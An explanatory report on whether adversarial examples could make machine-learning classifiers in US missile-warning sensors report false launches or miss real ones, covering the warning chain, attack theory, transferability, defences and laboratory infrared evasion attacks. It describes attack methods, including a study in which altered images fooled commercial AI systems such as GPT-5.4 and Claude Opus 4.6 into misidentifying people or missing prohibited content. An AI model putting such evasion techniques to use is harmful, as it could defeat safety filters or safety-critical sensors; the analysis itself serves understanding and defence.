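# Adversarial examples against machine-learning classifiers in missile warning and related sensors

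## How missile warning works and where a learned classifier fits

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and telling commanders and governments in time to act. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers, and in 1970 it launched the first of a series of infrared warning satellites that stayed in service until 2026. Today a satellite usually detects a launch first, radars detect the missile later, and people on shift decide what to report. Software does much of the sorting between the sensors and those people, and some of that software now learns its rules from examples.

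A learned classifier sorts inputs into classes by a rule fitted to training data, whereas older programs follow a rule that an engineer wrote. Learned classifiers have a well-documented weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a wrong answer. In the familiar cases, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gives it a different label. The question for missile warning is whether someone could similarly make a system report launches that never happened or miss launches that did.

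No published experiment has tested a classifier from a real missile-warning system. The evidence is indirect and comes from theory, laboratory attacks on infrared and radar classifiers, outdoor tests, records of past warning errors and analysts' judgement. How much this evidence matters depends on where a classifier would sit in the warning chain and what other checks surround it.

### One launch, from plume to report

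The most detailed public source on the US missile warning chain is probably a September 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Some of its 111 pages are redacted. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained it in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, examines the text in detail. Hayes cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced this one and that much of the equipment may have changed, but he thinks the main design still holds.

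When an intercontinental missile launches, infrared sensors in orbit detect the heat of its plume against the background of the Earth. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the satellites that carry these sensors. The established ones are in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each keeps the same part of the globe in constant view. They send their data to a control station at Buckley, in Colorado, where software and a crew turn it into an event report. Reports of strategic interest go over one network to Strategic Command and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Reports of shorter-range missiles go over another network to the forces in the region concerned.

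The plume disappears when the engines burn out. Some minutes later, the missile climbs into the beams of the early-warning radars, which the 2011 instruction places in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among other sites. A radar sends out its own signal and measures the echo, so it can follow a cold object without a plume. Staff compare the radar track with the satellite report. The commander of NORAD then validates the event, assesses it and warns the two governments. All of this must happen during the missile's flight, which takes less than 30 minutes according to *Bolt Out of the Blue* (Nuño and Standley, War on the Rocks, 2018).

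Most of what the crews handle is less dramatic. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, compared with hundreds a day during a war such as the one in Ukraine. The crews also see test firings, space launches and aircraft afterburners.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command divides missile warning into three roles. One of them, detection, means identifying a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against known satellites and background noise like the aurora, solar glare and interference. If noise has the characteristics of a launch, the sensor system or its operator may report a launch.

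The next step is discrimination, in which analysts and software assess whether an event already judged real threatens US interests, based on its location, direction and similar features. A scheduled space launch, for example, is a real event but not a threat. (In missile defence, "discrimination" usually refers to the different problem of telling warheads from decoys.) Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer link or by voice, with the who, what, when and where that decision-makers need.

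A learned classifier could be used for detection or for discrimination. A mistake in detection would produce a false alarm or miss a real event, whereas a mistake in discrimination would mislabel a real event but leave it on the screen.

People review the system's output before a warning goes out. In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile message, which is meant to prevent accidental releases. A site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war. The Missile Warning Center, which oversees the regional reports, has to judge whether the data are real or false. It passes on a worst case and marks whatever it knows to be false. If a system fault keeps producing errors, the crew may switch off the outgoing links until the fault is fixed. An adversarial example would have to get past all these checks to cause a false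 warning. But if the software had already filtered out a real launch, the operators might have nothing on their screens to question.

### The threshold

Detectors of this kind, learned or not, typically reduce what the sensor measured to a score and compare the score with a threshold. Write *s(x)* for the score of an input *x*, and *t* for the threshold. The system reports a launch when *s(x)* is greater than *t*. It can go wrong in two ways:

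- a false alarm, the report of a launch that did not happen, with probability *F(t)* = P(*s(x)* > *t* given no launch);
- a miss, a real launch that the system does not report, with probability *M(t)* = P(*s(x)* ≤ *t* given a launch).

Lowering the threshold *t* makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, and raising it does the reverse. A better sensor or classifier can make both errors rarer at once, because it moves the scores of launches and non-launches further apart.

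The 2011 instruction makes the same point. In it, Strategic Command describes an adjustable relationship between how well each warning role does its job and its rate of anomalous reports, and adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". As long as some harmless events score as high as some launches, a threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms will also make the system miss some launches.

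Some invented numbers show how much the detector's threshold matters. Suppose 3,000 harmless events reach the detector each month. If it wrongly reports one in 1,000, it raises three false alarms a month. A stricter threshold that cuts the rate to one in 100,000 would reduce this to an average of one false alarm in a little under three years, but it would also reject some faint real launches.

The instruction's definitions of error for the regional system are similar but not identical to these. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, so it can include a real launch that nobody should have reported. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release. Both definitions depend on what a person released, regardless of the software's score.

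A triggering attack aims to cause a false alarm or, more generally, to make a classifier report an object that is not there. A masking attack aims to cause a miss or, more generally, to hide a real object from a classifier. Both undermine the usual way of choosing a threshold. Engineers estimate *F(t)* from aurora, glare and other natural sources, so they learn how often natural inputs will exceed *t* but very little about how often an attacker could find the rare inputs that do.

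### Strategic and theatre warning

The United States has two kinds of missile warning, strategic and theatre. Strategic warning covers attacks on the scale of nuclear war. Its reports go to the president, and a false one could influence a decision about nuclear weapons. Strategic Command requires this warning to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with "little room for error". Theatre warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and allies in a region. Those missiles arrive quickly, so commanders there have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which reports go out as fast as possible and everyone accepts that more of them will be false. A false theatre report may send soldiers into shelters unnecessarily.

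Hayes doubts that the strategic standard can be met. He argues that real-world information normally arrives degraded, and that a system designed around unambiguous information may mislead the people who depend on it. His objection seems right, since the instruction that requires unambiguous warning also states that anomalous reports will always occur.

The theatre and strategic systems also share satellites and a control station, although they are formally separate. Hayes points out that bad data or a fault in the shared part could therefore affect both. An error by a learned classifier in the shared processing could do the same. The classifier could apply a different threshold for each group of users, but an altered input that shifted its scores might shift them for every group.

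### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

The main protection against a false strategic warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. Solar glare can resemble a missile plume in infrared data, but it doesn't produce a radar echo on a ballistic path. Strategic Command includes dual phenomenology in its measure of readiness through "warning coverage", which reflects the ability to detect long-range launches with both sensor types. Each type is rated green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, red if it covers less than 25 percent, and yellow in between.

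A second infrared satellite helps less. The instruction calls for "stereo" coverage of regions of interest, in which two satellites view the same plume from different angles. This locates the plume and should expose a reflection that is visible from only one side, but it doesn't rule out a large fire, which is hot from every angle.

Nuño and Standley give a different pair as their example, infrared sensors and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. That pair can establish that an attack is nuclear, though only once a weapon has gone off. They also describe the price of asking for agreement. If each sensor may report by itself, more sensors mean a better chance of detection. If the ground software waits for several to agree, the chance of a report goes down, a problem that insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". Their case concerns explosion detectors, but the arithmetic is general.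 Take two sensors that each catch 95 percent of real launches and each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless events, and assume that their errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting | Real launches reported | Harmless events reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 1% |
| Both sensors must agree | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.75% | 1.99% |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms a hundredfold in this example and roughly doubles the misses. Assuming that the sensors err independently is reasonable for natural causes, at least when the two rely on different physics, but not for an opponent who can attack both at once. Under a strict agreement rule, a triggering attack has to produce false evidence in both sensors, while a masking attack has to succeed against only one.

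US practice is looser than a strict two-sensor rule. In Hayes's account, the second sensor helps determine how threatening an event is after a satellite has detected it. A launch that only one type of sensor detects can therefore still be reported to a person, but with less confidence.

### The satellite fleet in late 2026

The missile warning fleet is between generations of satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that in September the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that began in 1970. That leaves the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) to provide missile warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* lists six active satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two active sensors on host satellites in highly elliptical orbits, which keep them over the far north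 for long periods. Two older sensors are in reserve.

Every planned successor is late or in doubt. The first geosynchronous satellite of the next generation, Next-Gen OPIR (for "overhead persistent infrared"), was due to launch in 2025. Albon's earlier report, *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, attributed the delay to 2026 to a crowded launch schedule. The launch has since slipped to 2027, according to OutRocket's *USSF-57*, an unofficial launch-tracking page. The Space Force has also asked to cancel the programme's two polar satellites, after spending more than $3 billion on them, and to rely on lower orbits for the Arctic, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program*. In medium orbit, where the Pentagon plans 24 to 36 warning satellites, the first launch has moved from late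 2026 to spring 2027, MeriTalk reported.

The largest change is under way in low orbit, where the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon office founded in 2019, plans a network of at least 300 to 500 small satellites. Its first operational batch includes 126 satellites that relay data and 28 that track missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026). The recent launches have carried relays. The agency launched 42 in the autumn of 2025 and then paused to fix faults in them, according to Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026). Another 21 followed in July 2026, and *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military* (2026) records a further launch in October. The first of the 28 trackers should launch in the first half of 2027, according to the launch-tracking site's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking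 Layer A*. The agency began launching a demonstration batch in 2023, but the United States still depends on SBIRS for operational warning from space.

A satellite in low orbit moves fast relative to the ground and has any one place in view for only about ten minutes. According to GAO, this speed makes it harder to separate a target from background clutter, among other problems. Designers therefore have more reason to want a classifier that adapts to a changing background, but the classifier also encounters more backgrounds that it could misjudge.

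### What machine learning could do, and what is in service

The most obvious use for a learned classifier is filtering clutter. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, reported that Northrop Grumman was developing a program named False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space Force. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into one moving object, and the program is meant to recognise tracks that are not missiles. This would be useful because Space Force crews deal with thousands of potential missile incidents a month. The company intended the program for SBIRS and hoped to deliver it in early 2025, but the article is not evidence that the Space Force put it into service. Such a filter is meant to reduce false alarms, but its dangerous error would be to discard the track of a real missile.

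A classifier might also do typing, which means identifying the kind of missile that produced a plume. The 2011 instruction treats mistyping as a separate error because the type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". A classifier that mistook a regional missile for a strategic one would be right that a launch had occurred but would seriously mislead its users.

A learned model could also be used for sensor fusion, which combines data or verdicts from several sensors into one judgement. Chinese researchers have published experiments in which a learned model fuses infrared and radar data. In a warning system, such a model would compare the output of both sensors inside one program, whereas dual phenomenology leaves that comparison to separate systems and to people. The sensors would still rely on different physics, but their evidence would reach the operator through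 a single learned rule, which could have its own faults.

The best public evidence of machine learning in operational US missile warning concerns FORGE, the new ground system that processes data from SBIRS and will do the same for its successors. Space Operations Command announced that the warning squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's mission data processing for operations on 23 September 2025. The claim that FORGE uses machine learning comes from SciTec, the contractor that writes the processing applications. SciTec advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says that the result detects more and stealthier threats, and detects them sooner.

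That is a company's description of its own product, and it doesn't specify what the learned components do. "Throughout the stack" could mean a model that cleans up images before conventional software takes over, or one whose score decides whether an operator hears of an event at all. An adversarial example would matter far more in the second case. Some learned component is probably at work in US missile warning today, but the company's claim doesn't show that a learned classifier decides whether to report an event. Hayes writes that the modern system is "no doubt" supplemented with AI applications, but this is his assumption, and the instruction he analyses is too old to settle the question.

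The low-orbit tracking satellites will move some of the sorting into space. According to GAO, a processor on board will take the raw infrared images, pick out potential missiles, and form tracks that record each object's position, motion and brightness. It will then convert each track into a standard message and send it to the ground. Either a trained model or conventional signal processing could pick out the potential missiles. With either, if the processor missed a faint launch, it would form no track and the crew on the ground would receive no message about it.

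## Why small changes to an input can flip a classifier

A detector's decision boundary is the set of inputs *x* whose score *s(x)* equals the threshold *t*. An attacker wants to push an input across that boundary with the smallest possible change, or at least one no larger than circumstances allow.

### The attacker's problem

Write *f(x)* for the class that a classifier gives to an input *x*, and *c(x)* for the correct class. The attacker adds a change *δ* to an input that the classifier gets right. The result, *x* + *δ*, is an adversarial example if

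- *f(x + δ)* ≠ *c(x)*, so that the classifier now gets it wrong, and
- the size of *δ* is at most *e*, a limit small enough to leave the correct class unchanged.

The size of a change usually means either the largest change to any single input value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Another version of the problem is to find the smallest change *δ* that flips the classifier, with no preset limit on its size.

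In a masking attack on a launch detector, the attacker starts with a real launch, where *s(x)* > *t*, and looks for a *δ* that lowers the score to *t* or below. In a triggering attack, the attacker starts with a harmless event and looks for a *δ* that raises the score above *t*. The detector has only two classes, so any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. A classifier that identifies the type of missile has more classes, and the attacker may want a particular wrong answer. Researchers call this a targeted attack, and it generally takes a larger change than causing any error at all.

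The limit *e* is somewhat artificial. In image research it usually represents the largest change a person wouldn't notice, but a warning crew has no unaltered original to compare with the sensor data. The relevant limit for a warning sensor is how much an attacker could physically change the scene or the signal, which could be much more or much less than *e*.

### Many small changes add up

The modern research began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who looked in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, the crafted changes left no answers correct, while random noise about 16 times as large still left 51 percent correct, even though a person could hardly read the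 digits.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes can flip a neural network's output because the network is too linear. Early explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. A linear score is a weighted sum, *s(x)* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by *e* and lowers every input with a negative weight by *e*, all the small changes raise the score.

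Suppose that the weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over *n* inputs, so that each weight is either 1/√*n* or −1/√*n*. Each altered input then moves the score by *e*/√*n*, and all *n* together move it by *e*√*n*. If each input changes by *e* in a random direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is just *e*. For *e* = 0.02:

| Number of inputs | Shift in the worst direction | Typical shift in a random direction |
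|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved that vulnerability grows with the square root of *n* for a wide class of deep networks before training. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to *n*, but individual weights usually get smaller as a neuron gains inputs. In the 2018 paper's experiments, the square-root rule still held after training, though strong penalties on the network's sensitivity weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

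An attack works only if it shifts the score by more than the gap between the score and the threshold. If a bright plume scores 1.0 above the threshold, the attacker in this example can hide it in the 10,000-input case but not in the 25-input case. A faint plume that scores 0.05 above the threshold is vulnerable in both.

### Few pixels, many frames

A distant missile may appear as a point source, which fills only one or a few pixels. A classifier for a patch of five by five pixels has 25 inputs, whereas one for an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. By the arithmetic above, the attacker has a twentieth as much room on the patch.

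Experiments with ordinary images support the direction of this argument, but the effect is smaller than the toy example predicts. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank three collections of images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks for each size, 192 in all. They then measured the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90 percent of the images. The change needed was about six to more than 20 times smaller for the largest images than for the smallest. The toy example predicts a factor of 39, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels and the squared change needed is proportional to 1/*n*. Even the smallest images had 12,288 values each, so the experiment doesn't test classifiers with close to 25 inputs.

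A warning sensor observes an event repeatedly, so a classifier that takes in a whole recording of 25 pixels over 400 frames has 10,000 inputs, and the possible shift is back to 2.0. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, attacked a network on 85 sets of time series. A one-step attack cut its accuracy by 43 percent on average, and a repeated version cut it by 57 percent. Short series were harder to attack, and the set with the shortest, 24 points long, was the second hardest. Length wasn't the only factor, since three of the six hardest sets contained simulated data.

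A long recording helps only an attacker who can alter most of it. Someone who can alter just 25 of the 10,000 inputs moves the score by 25 × 0.02/100, or 0.005, which is less than in the 25-input case. So a point source seems to leave less room for attack than a large image, but how much less depends on the length of the recording and how much of it the attacker can alter.

### Competing explanations

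The linear account is probably incomplete. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow different linear rules in different regions of inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same one if the linear explanation held exactly. It also reported that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that a linear approximation predicted most of the damage. The two results may be compatible, since a path can cross many regions whose rules are nearly alike.

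Another account puts the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that datasets contain patterns that predict the correct class but that tiny changes can destroy. A network can learn to rely on these patterns even though a person would not use them.

Other researchers have proposed a geometric explanation. One theorem assumes that the inputs of a class are spread over an *n*-dimensional cube with a density of at most *U*, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then, with probability at least 1 − *U*exp(−π*r*²)/(2π*r*), a random input from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance *r*. For a fixed average change per pixel, *r* grows with √*n*, so the probability approaches 1 as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and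 colleagues tested the density assumption and found that real image classes occupy a tiny share of the cube, which shrinks as images get larger. *U* therefore grows so fast that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The researchers still found that larger images were easier to attack, but did not establish why.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For small colour images with 3,072 values each, this set extended in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs of the class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into the set. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool. This is a correlation,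 but a simplified mathematical model in the same paper supports the view that the lower dimension makes them harder to fool.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed another cause, which is that networks store more features than they have room for and the features interfere with each other. They also wrote that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism. So nobody can calculate from theory how vulnerable an untested warning classifier is, and someone would have to attack it and measure the result.

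### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model and can calculate how the score responds to each input. The simplest method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every input by *e* in whichever direction increases the model's error. On a linear model, this is the same as the toy example. One network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the images altered this way.

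A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods for such an attacker: submitting trial inputs and reading the scores, submitting them and reading only the labels, or building adversarial examples on a substitute model and relying on them to transfer to the real one. An outsider can hardly submit thousands of trial inputs to a missile-warning system and read its outputs, so transfer matters most here.

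Adversarial examples built on one classifier can also fool others, but the success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built on one digit classifier caused error rates of 2 to 87 percent on others. Wang and colleagues found that a standard repeated attack fooled its source network 99.6 percent of the time, a similar network 36.5 percent of the time, and a network of a very different design 7.5 percent of the time. One of the best newer methods raised that last figure to 75.3 percent. Targeted attacks transferred less well, and most methods almost never succeeded against four of the five defended models.

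In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only publicly available models, then tested them on commercial systems whose internals they couldn't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get the systems to misidentify people or overlook prohibited content, with success rates ranging from 22 to 100 percent across six systems.

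Adversarial examples probably transfer between separately trained models because the models learn similar things. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one set of weights also lines up with the other. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the models also learn the same fragile patterns. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on whether two detectors shared an underlying network, earlier training or data.

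A warning classifier trained on secret sensor data would share less with public models than commercial image systems do, so the high transfer rates that Zhang and colleagues reported are a poor guide to how often attacks would transfer to it. But secrecy is weak protection if the developers started from a public network, or if an opponent has similar data from its own satellites. According to the deepfake study, a low transfer rate may also mean that the substitute model was badly matched to the target, not that the target is robust.

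*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. A laboratory can report an average over a thousand attempts, but an attacker trying to hide a real launch might get only one, with no way to check beforehand that it would work.

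### From edited data to a changed scene

Most of these experiments use digital attacks, which edit the data a model receives. Doing that to a warning system would mean breaking into it, and an intruder with that much access might have simpler options than an adversarial example. A physical attack changes the scene or signal that the sensor measures, so it needs no access to the computers. It is harder, though, because the change has to survive distance, viewing angle, weather and sensor noise, which the attacker usually can't control or know exactly in advance.

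In the toy example, the full shift of *e*√*n* requires every input to move in the right direction. If blur or a slight misalignment leaves only a fraction *q* of them moving the right way, the shift is (2*q* − 1)*e*√*n*. With 10,000 inputs, the shift falls from 2.0 to 1.0 if three-quarters of them move the right way, and to zero if half do. Fine patterns weaken most, because a sensor that averages neighbouring points mixes the increases with the decreases.

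Attackers can compensate by looking for a change that works on average over many conditions. One method that Wang and colleagues review places the altered image on a random three-dimensional object and varies the viewpoint and lighting during the calculation. Changes found this way are usually larger or coarser. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in transfer, where very faint changes almost never worked and stronger, more visible ones often did.

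Physical attacks can still work. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which printed adversarial images fooled a network through a camera. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested transfer between eight models in the physical domain and found none completely robust, although the error rate for one pair was only 0.6 percent. These tests show that an adversarial example can still work after a sensor captures it, but they took place at close range and don't show that it would work across hundreds or thousands of miles of air and space.

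### Defences

One defence is a second program that recognises adversarial examples and rejects them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors and defeated all of them. One had caught 98.5 percent of the adversarial digits made by an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, their attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger on average. On colour photographs, two of the detectors could catch 70 percent of adversarial examples only by also flagging 40 percent of normal images, which is too many false alarms for a warning crew to work with.

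Most later defences also failed. Zhang and colleagues recount that researchers broke seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018, and all thirteen in a set published between 2018 and 2020. In each case the attackers adapted their method to the defence. Tests against attackers who are unaware of a defence are therefore weak evidence that it works.

Adversarial training has held up better. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their digit classifier's error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model got 93.6 percent right without an attack and 75.28 percent under attack.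 The best ordinary model got 99.5 percent right without an attack. The defence therefore lowered normal accuracy by almost six percentage points, and the model still misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack. Even the 75.28 percent figure may overstate the model's robustness, since a stronger attack might find more errors.

Losing a few percentage points of accuracy could be a serious problem in missile warning. With the 3,000 harmless events a month assumed earlier, raising the error rate on those events by one percentage point would add 30 false alarms a month.

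Some defences are mathematically proven to stop any change below a certain size from altering the answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, these proofs typically don't cover all the changes that are too small for a person to notice, and the methods need a lot of computation. They also point out that adversarial training against one kind of change doesn't protect against others. Engineers hardening a warning classifier would have to guess which physical changes an opponent could make, and the classifier might remain vulnerable to any they missed.

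## Laboratory attacks on infrared classifiers

The physical changes an attacker can use depend on what the sensor measures. An ordinary camera records the visible light objects reflect, so a printed pattern can give each part of a surface almost any colour. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation objects emit, which depends mainly on their temperature and partly on their surface material. Its images have one brightness channel and much less texture than a photograph.

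A printed sticker soon takes on the temperature of the surface beneath it, so its pattern barely shows in a thermal image. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024), a paper on fooling infrared pedestrian detectors, notes that visible patterns don't work on these detectors for this reason. An attacker has to heat, cool or insulate something instead, which usually produces a few solid or blurred shapes rather than a fine pattern of pixels.

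In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how much this restriction weakens the attack. They attacked YOLOv3, a standard object detector, after training it to find people in thermal street images. They measured the effect on average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A digital pattern without physical restrictions lowered average precision by 75 percent, and a digital pattern made only of blurred hot spots lowered it by 64 percent. When people held a real board of small bulbs in front of a thermal camera, the drop was 34 percent. A blank board of the same size caused a drop of 15 percent, so the pattern itself accounted for only a little more than half of the bulb board's effect.

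### Detectors of distant targets

In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) built and then attacked a detector that is probably the closest published analogue to a missile-warning classifier. The detector moves a window of 40 by 74 pixels across a larger infrared image and decides at each step whether the window contains a target or only background. They had more than 13,800 images of ten targets, seen from 72 directions, and over 5,000 images of background clutter. They trained the network on three-quarters of these images, and it classified more than 99 percent of the rest correctly.

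The digital, white-box attack used the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues to alter the pixels around each target so that the detector would mistake the target for background. An expert could still recognise the targets, but the detector's performance fell by more than 40 percent. The paper doesn't specify which measure fell by that much or at what attack strength. The weakest changes had almost no effect, and stronger ones reduced performance progressively more.

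This experiment shows that near-perfect accuracy on ordinary infrared images does not protect a classifier from an attacker who knows the model and can edit the data. It is weaker evidence about point sources, because the target window has 2,960 pixels, about 118 times as many as a five-by-five patch. Under the square-root rule from the toy example, that gives the attacker about 11 times as much room. *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents another digital attack, developed partly because existing ones worked poorly on small targets, which is consistent with small targets giving an attacker less room.

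A separate field, infrared small target detection, deals with targets that are only a few pixels across and have no visible shape or texture. *TY-RIST* (Atrash, 2025) explains that older programs depend on experts to set their parameters, which limits how well they work on new scenes. Learned detectors have largely overtaken them. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds on three standard image sets. On average, five older methods found 62 to 79 percent of the targets, while five learned ones found 93 to 95 percent.

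There seems to be no published adversarial attack on these few-pixel test sets. The word "adversarial" is common in the field but usually refers to training in which two programs compete. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), for example, describes a 2019 design that splits detection between two parts, one to reduce misses and the other to reduce false alarms.

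Liu and colleagues tested how detectors handle accidental image degradation by adding noise, blur and other faults, then measuring how well the pixels each detector marked overlapped with the true target. DNANet, which had the best overlap of the existing detectors on clean images, lost 78 percent of its score under one kind of random noise and 62 percent under motion blur. Its average loss across nine kinds of fault was 47 percent.

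These faults were not attacks, but an attacker who can choose the worst change can do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size, so the losses are relevant to attacks too. For very small targets, the difference between the worst change and random noise may be fairly small. In the toy example, which has 25 inputs, the worst change shifts the score only five times as far as a typical random one. A detector of point sources might therefore be fairly hard to attack with subtle changes but still easy to disrupt with crude ones.

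As a remedy, Liu and colleagues proposed training the detector against a second network that looks for the most damaging faults. Their detector lost 44 percent of its overlap score on average, compared with 47 percent for DNANet, and three of the other learned detectors lost less than either. On clean images it also raised about twice as many false alarms as DNANet, averaged over the three test sets, which a warning crew might not accept for so small an improvement.

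None of these experiments tested a classifier of rocket plumes, which would be an even closer analogue. Such a classifier would probably rely on how a plume's brightness changes over time, so the attacks on time series described earlier may be a better guide to its weaknesses than attacks on images.

### Hiding people and vehicles at close range

Most physical attacks on thermal detectors have tried to hide a person. Researchers usually calculate where hot or cold areas would lower the detector's score most, recreate those areas with real materials, and film someone wearing or carrying them. After the bulb board, *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) used patches of insulating material. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used warm and cool blocks hidden under clothing, and *Adversarial Infrared Curves*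 (Hu and Shi, 2023) used cold strips. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an insulating patch with an outline learned by a program. All five teams tested their physical attacks on versions of YOLOv3 trained on thermal images. Except for the bulb board, the results below are success rates, the share of cases in which the detector failed to report the person.

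| Study | Distance | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 3–15 m | 1,853 frames per condition, from 20 videos | Average precision down 34%, or 15% with a blank board |
| Wei and colleagues | 4–6 m | About 200 frames per condition | 77–95% |
| Hu and colleagues | 3.8–8.6 m | 28 combinations of distance and angle | 41–100% |
| Hu and Shi | 4.8–8.4 m | Seven distances | 28–100%, average 67% |
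| Yong and colleagues | 15–45 m | One person walking towards the camera | 31–100% at a threshold of 0.5 |

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from calculation and how much from covering part of a person. When Wei and colleagues tested their patches digitally, the calculated shape in the calculated place succeeded 94 percent of the time, while other shapes in other places never did. But Hu and colleagues found that blocks in random positions succeeded 45 percent of the time, against 49 percent for blocks in calculated positions. In Hu and Shi's digital tests, a circle succeeded 97 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the curves they recommend.

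Vehicles have received less attention. Wei and colleagues hid a vehicle from a detector designed for aerial images in 696 of 750 video frames (93 percent). Hu and Shi tested their curves on six vehicle detectors, but only digitally. Their attack succeeded 42.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 77 percent against the corresponding pedestrian detectors. Zhu (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, later designed a physical attack using a three-dimensional model and applied it to a real car.

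The attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. The bulb board and the insulating patches were white-box attacks. The blocks, the curves and the attack in *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) were black-box attacks. The term "black-box" can be misleading, because designing the blocks and the curves still required submitting trial images to the detector and reading its scores. The blocks took an average of 473 images and the curves took 68.

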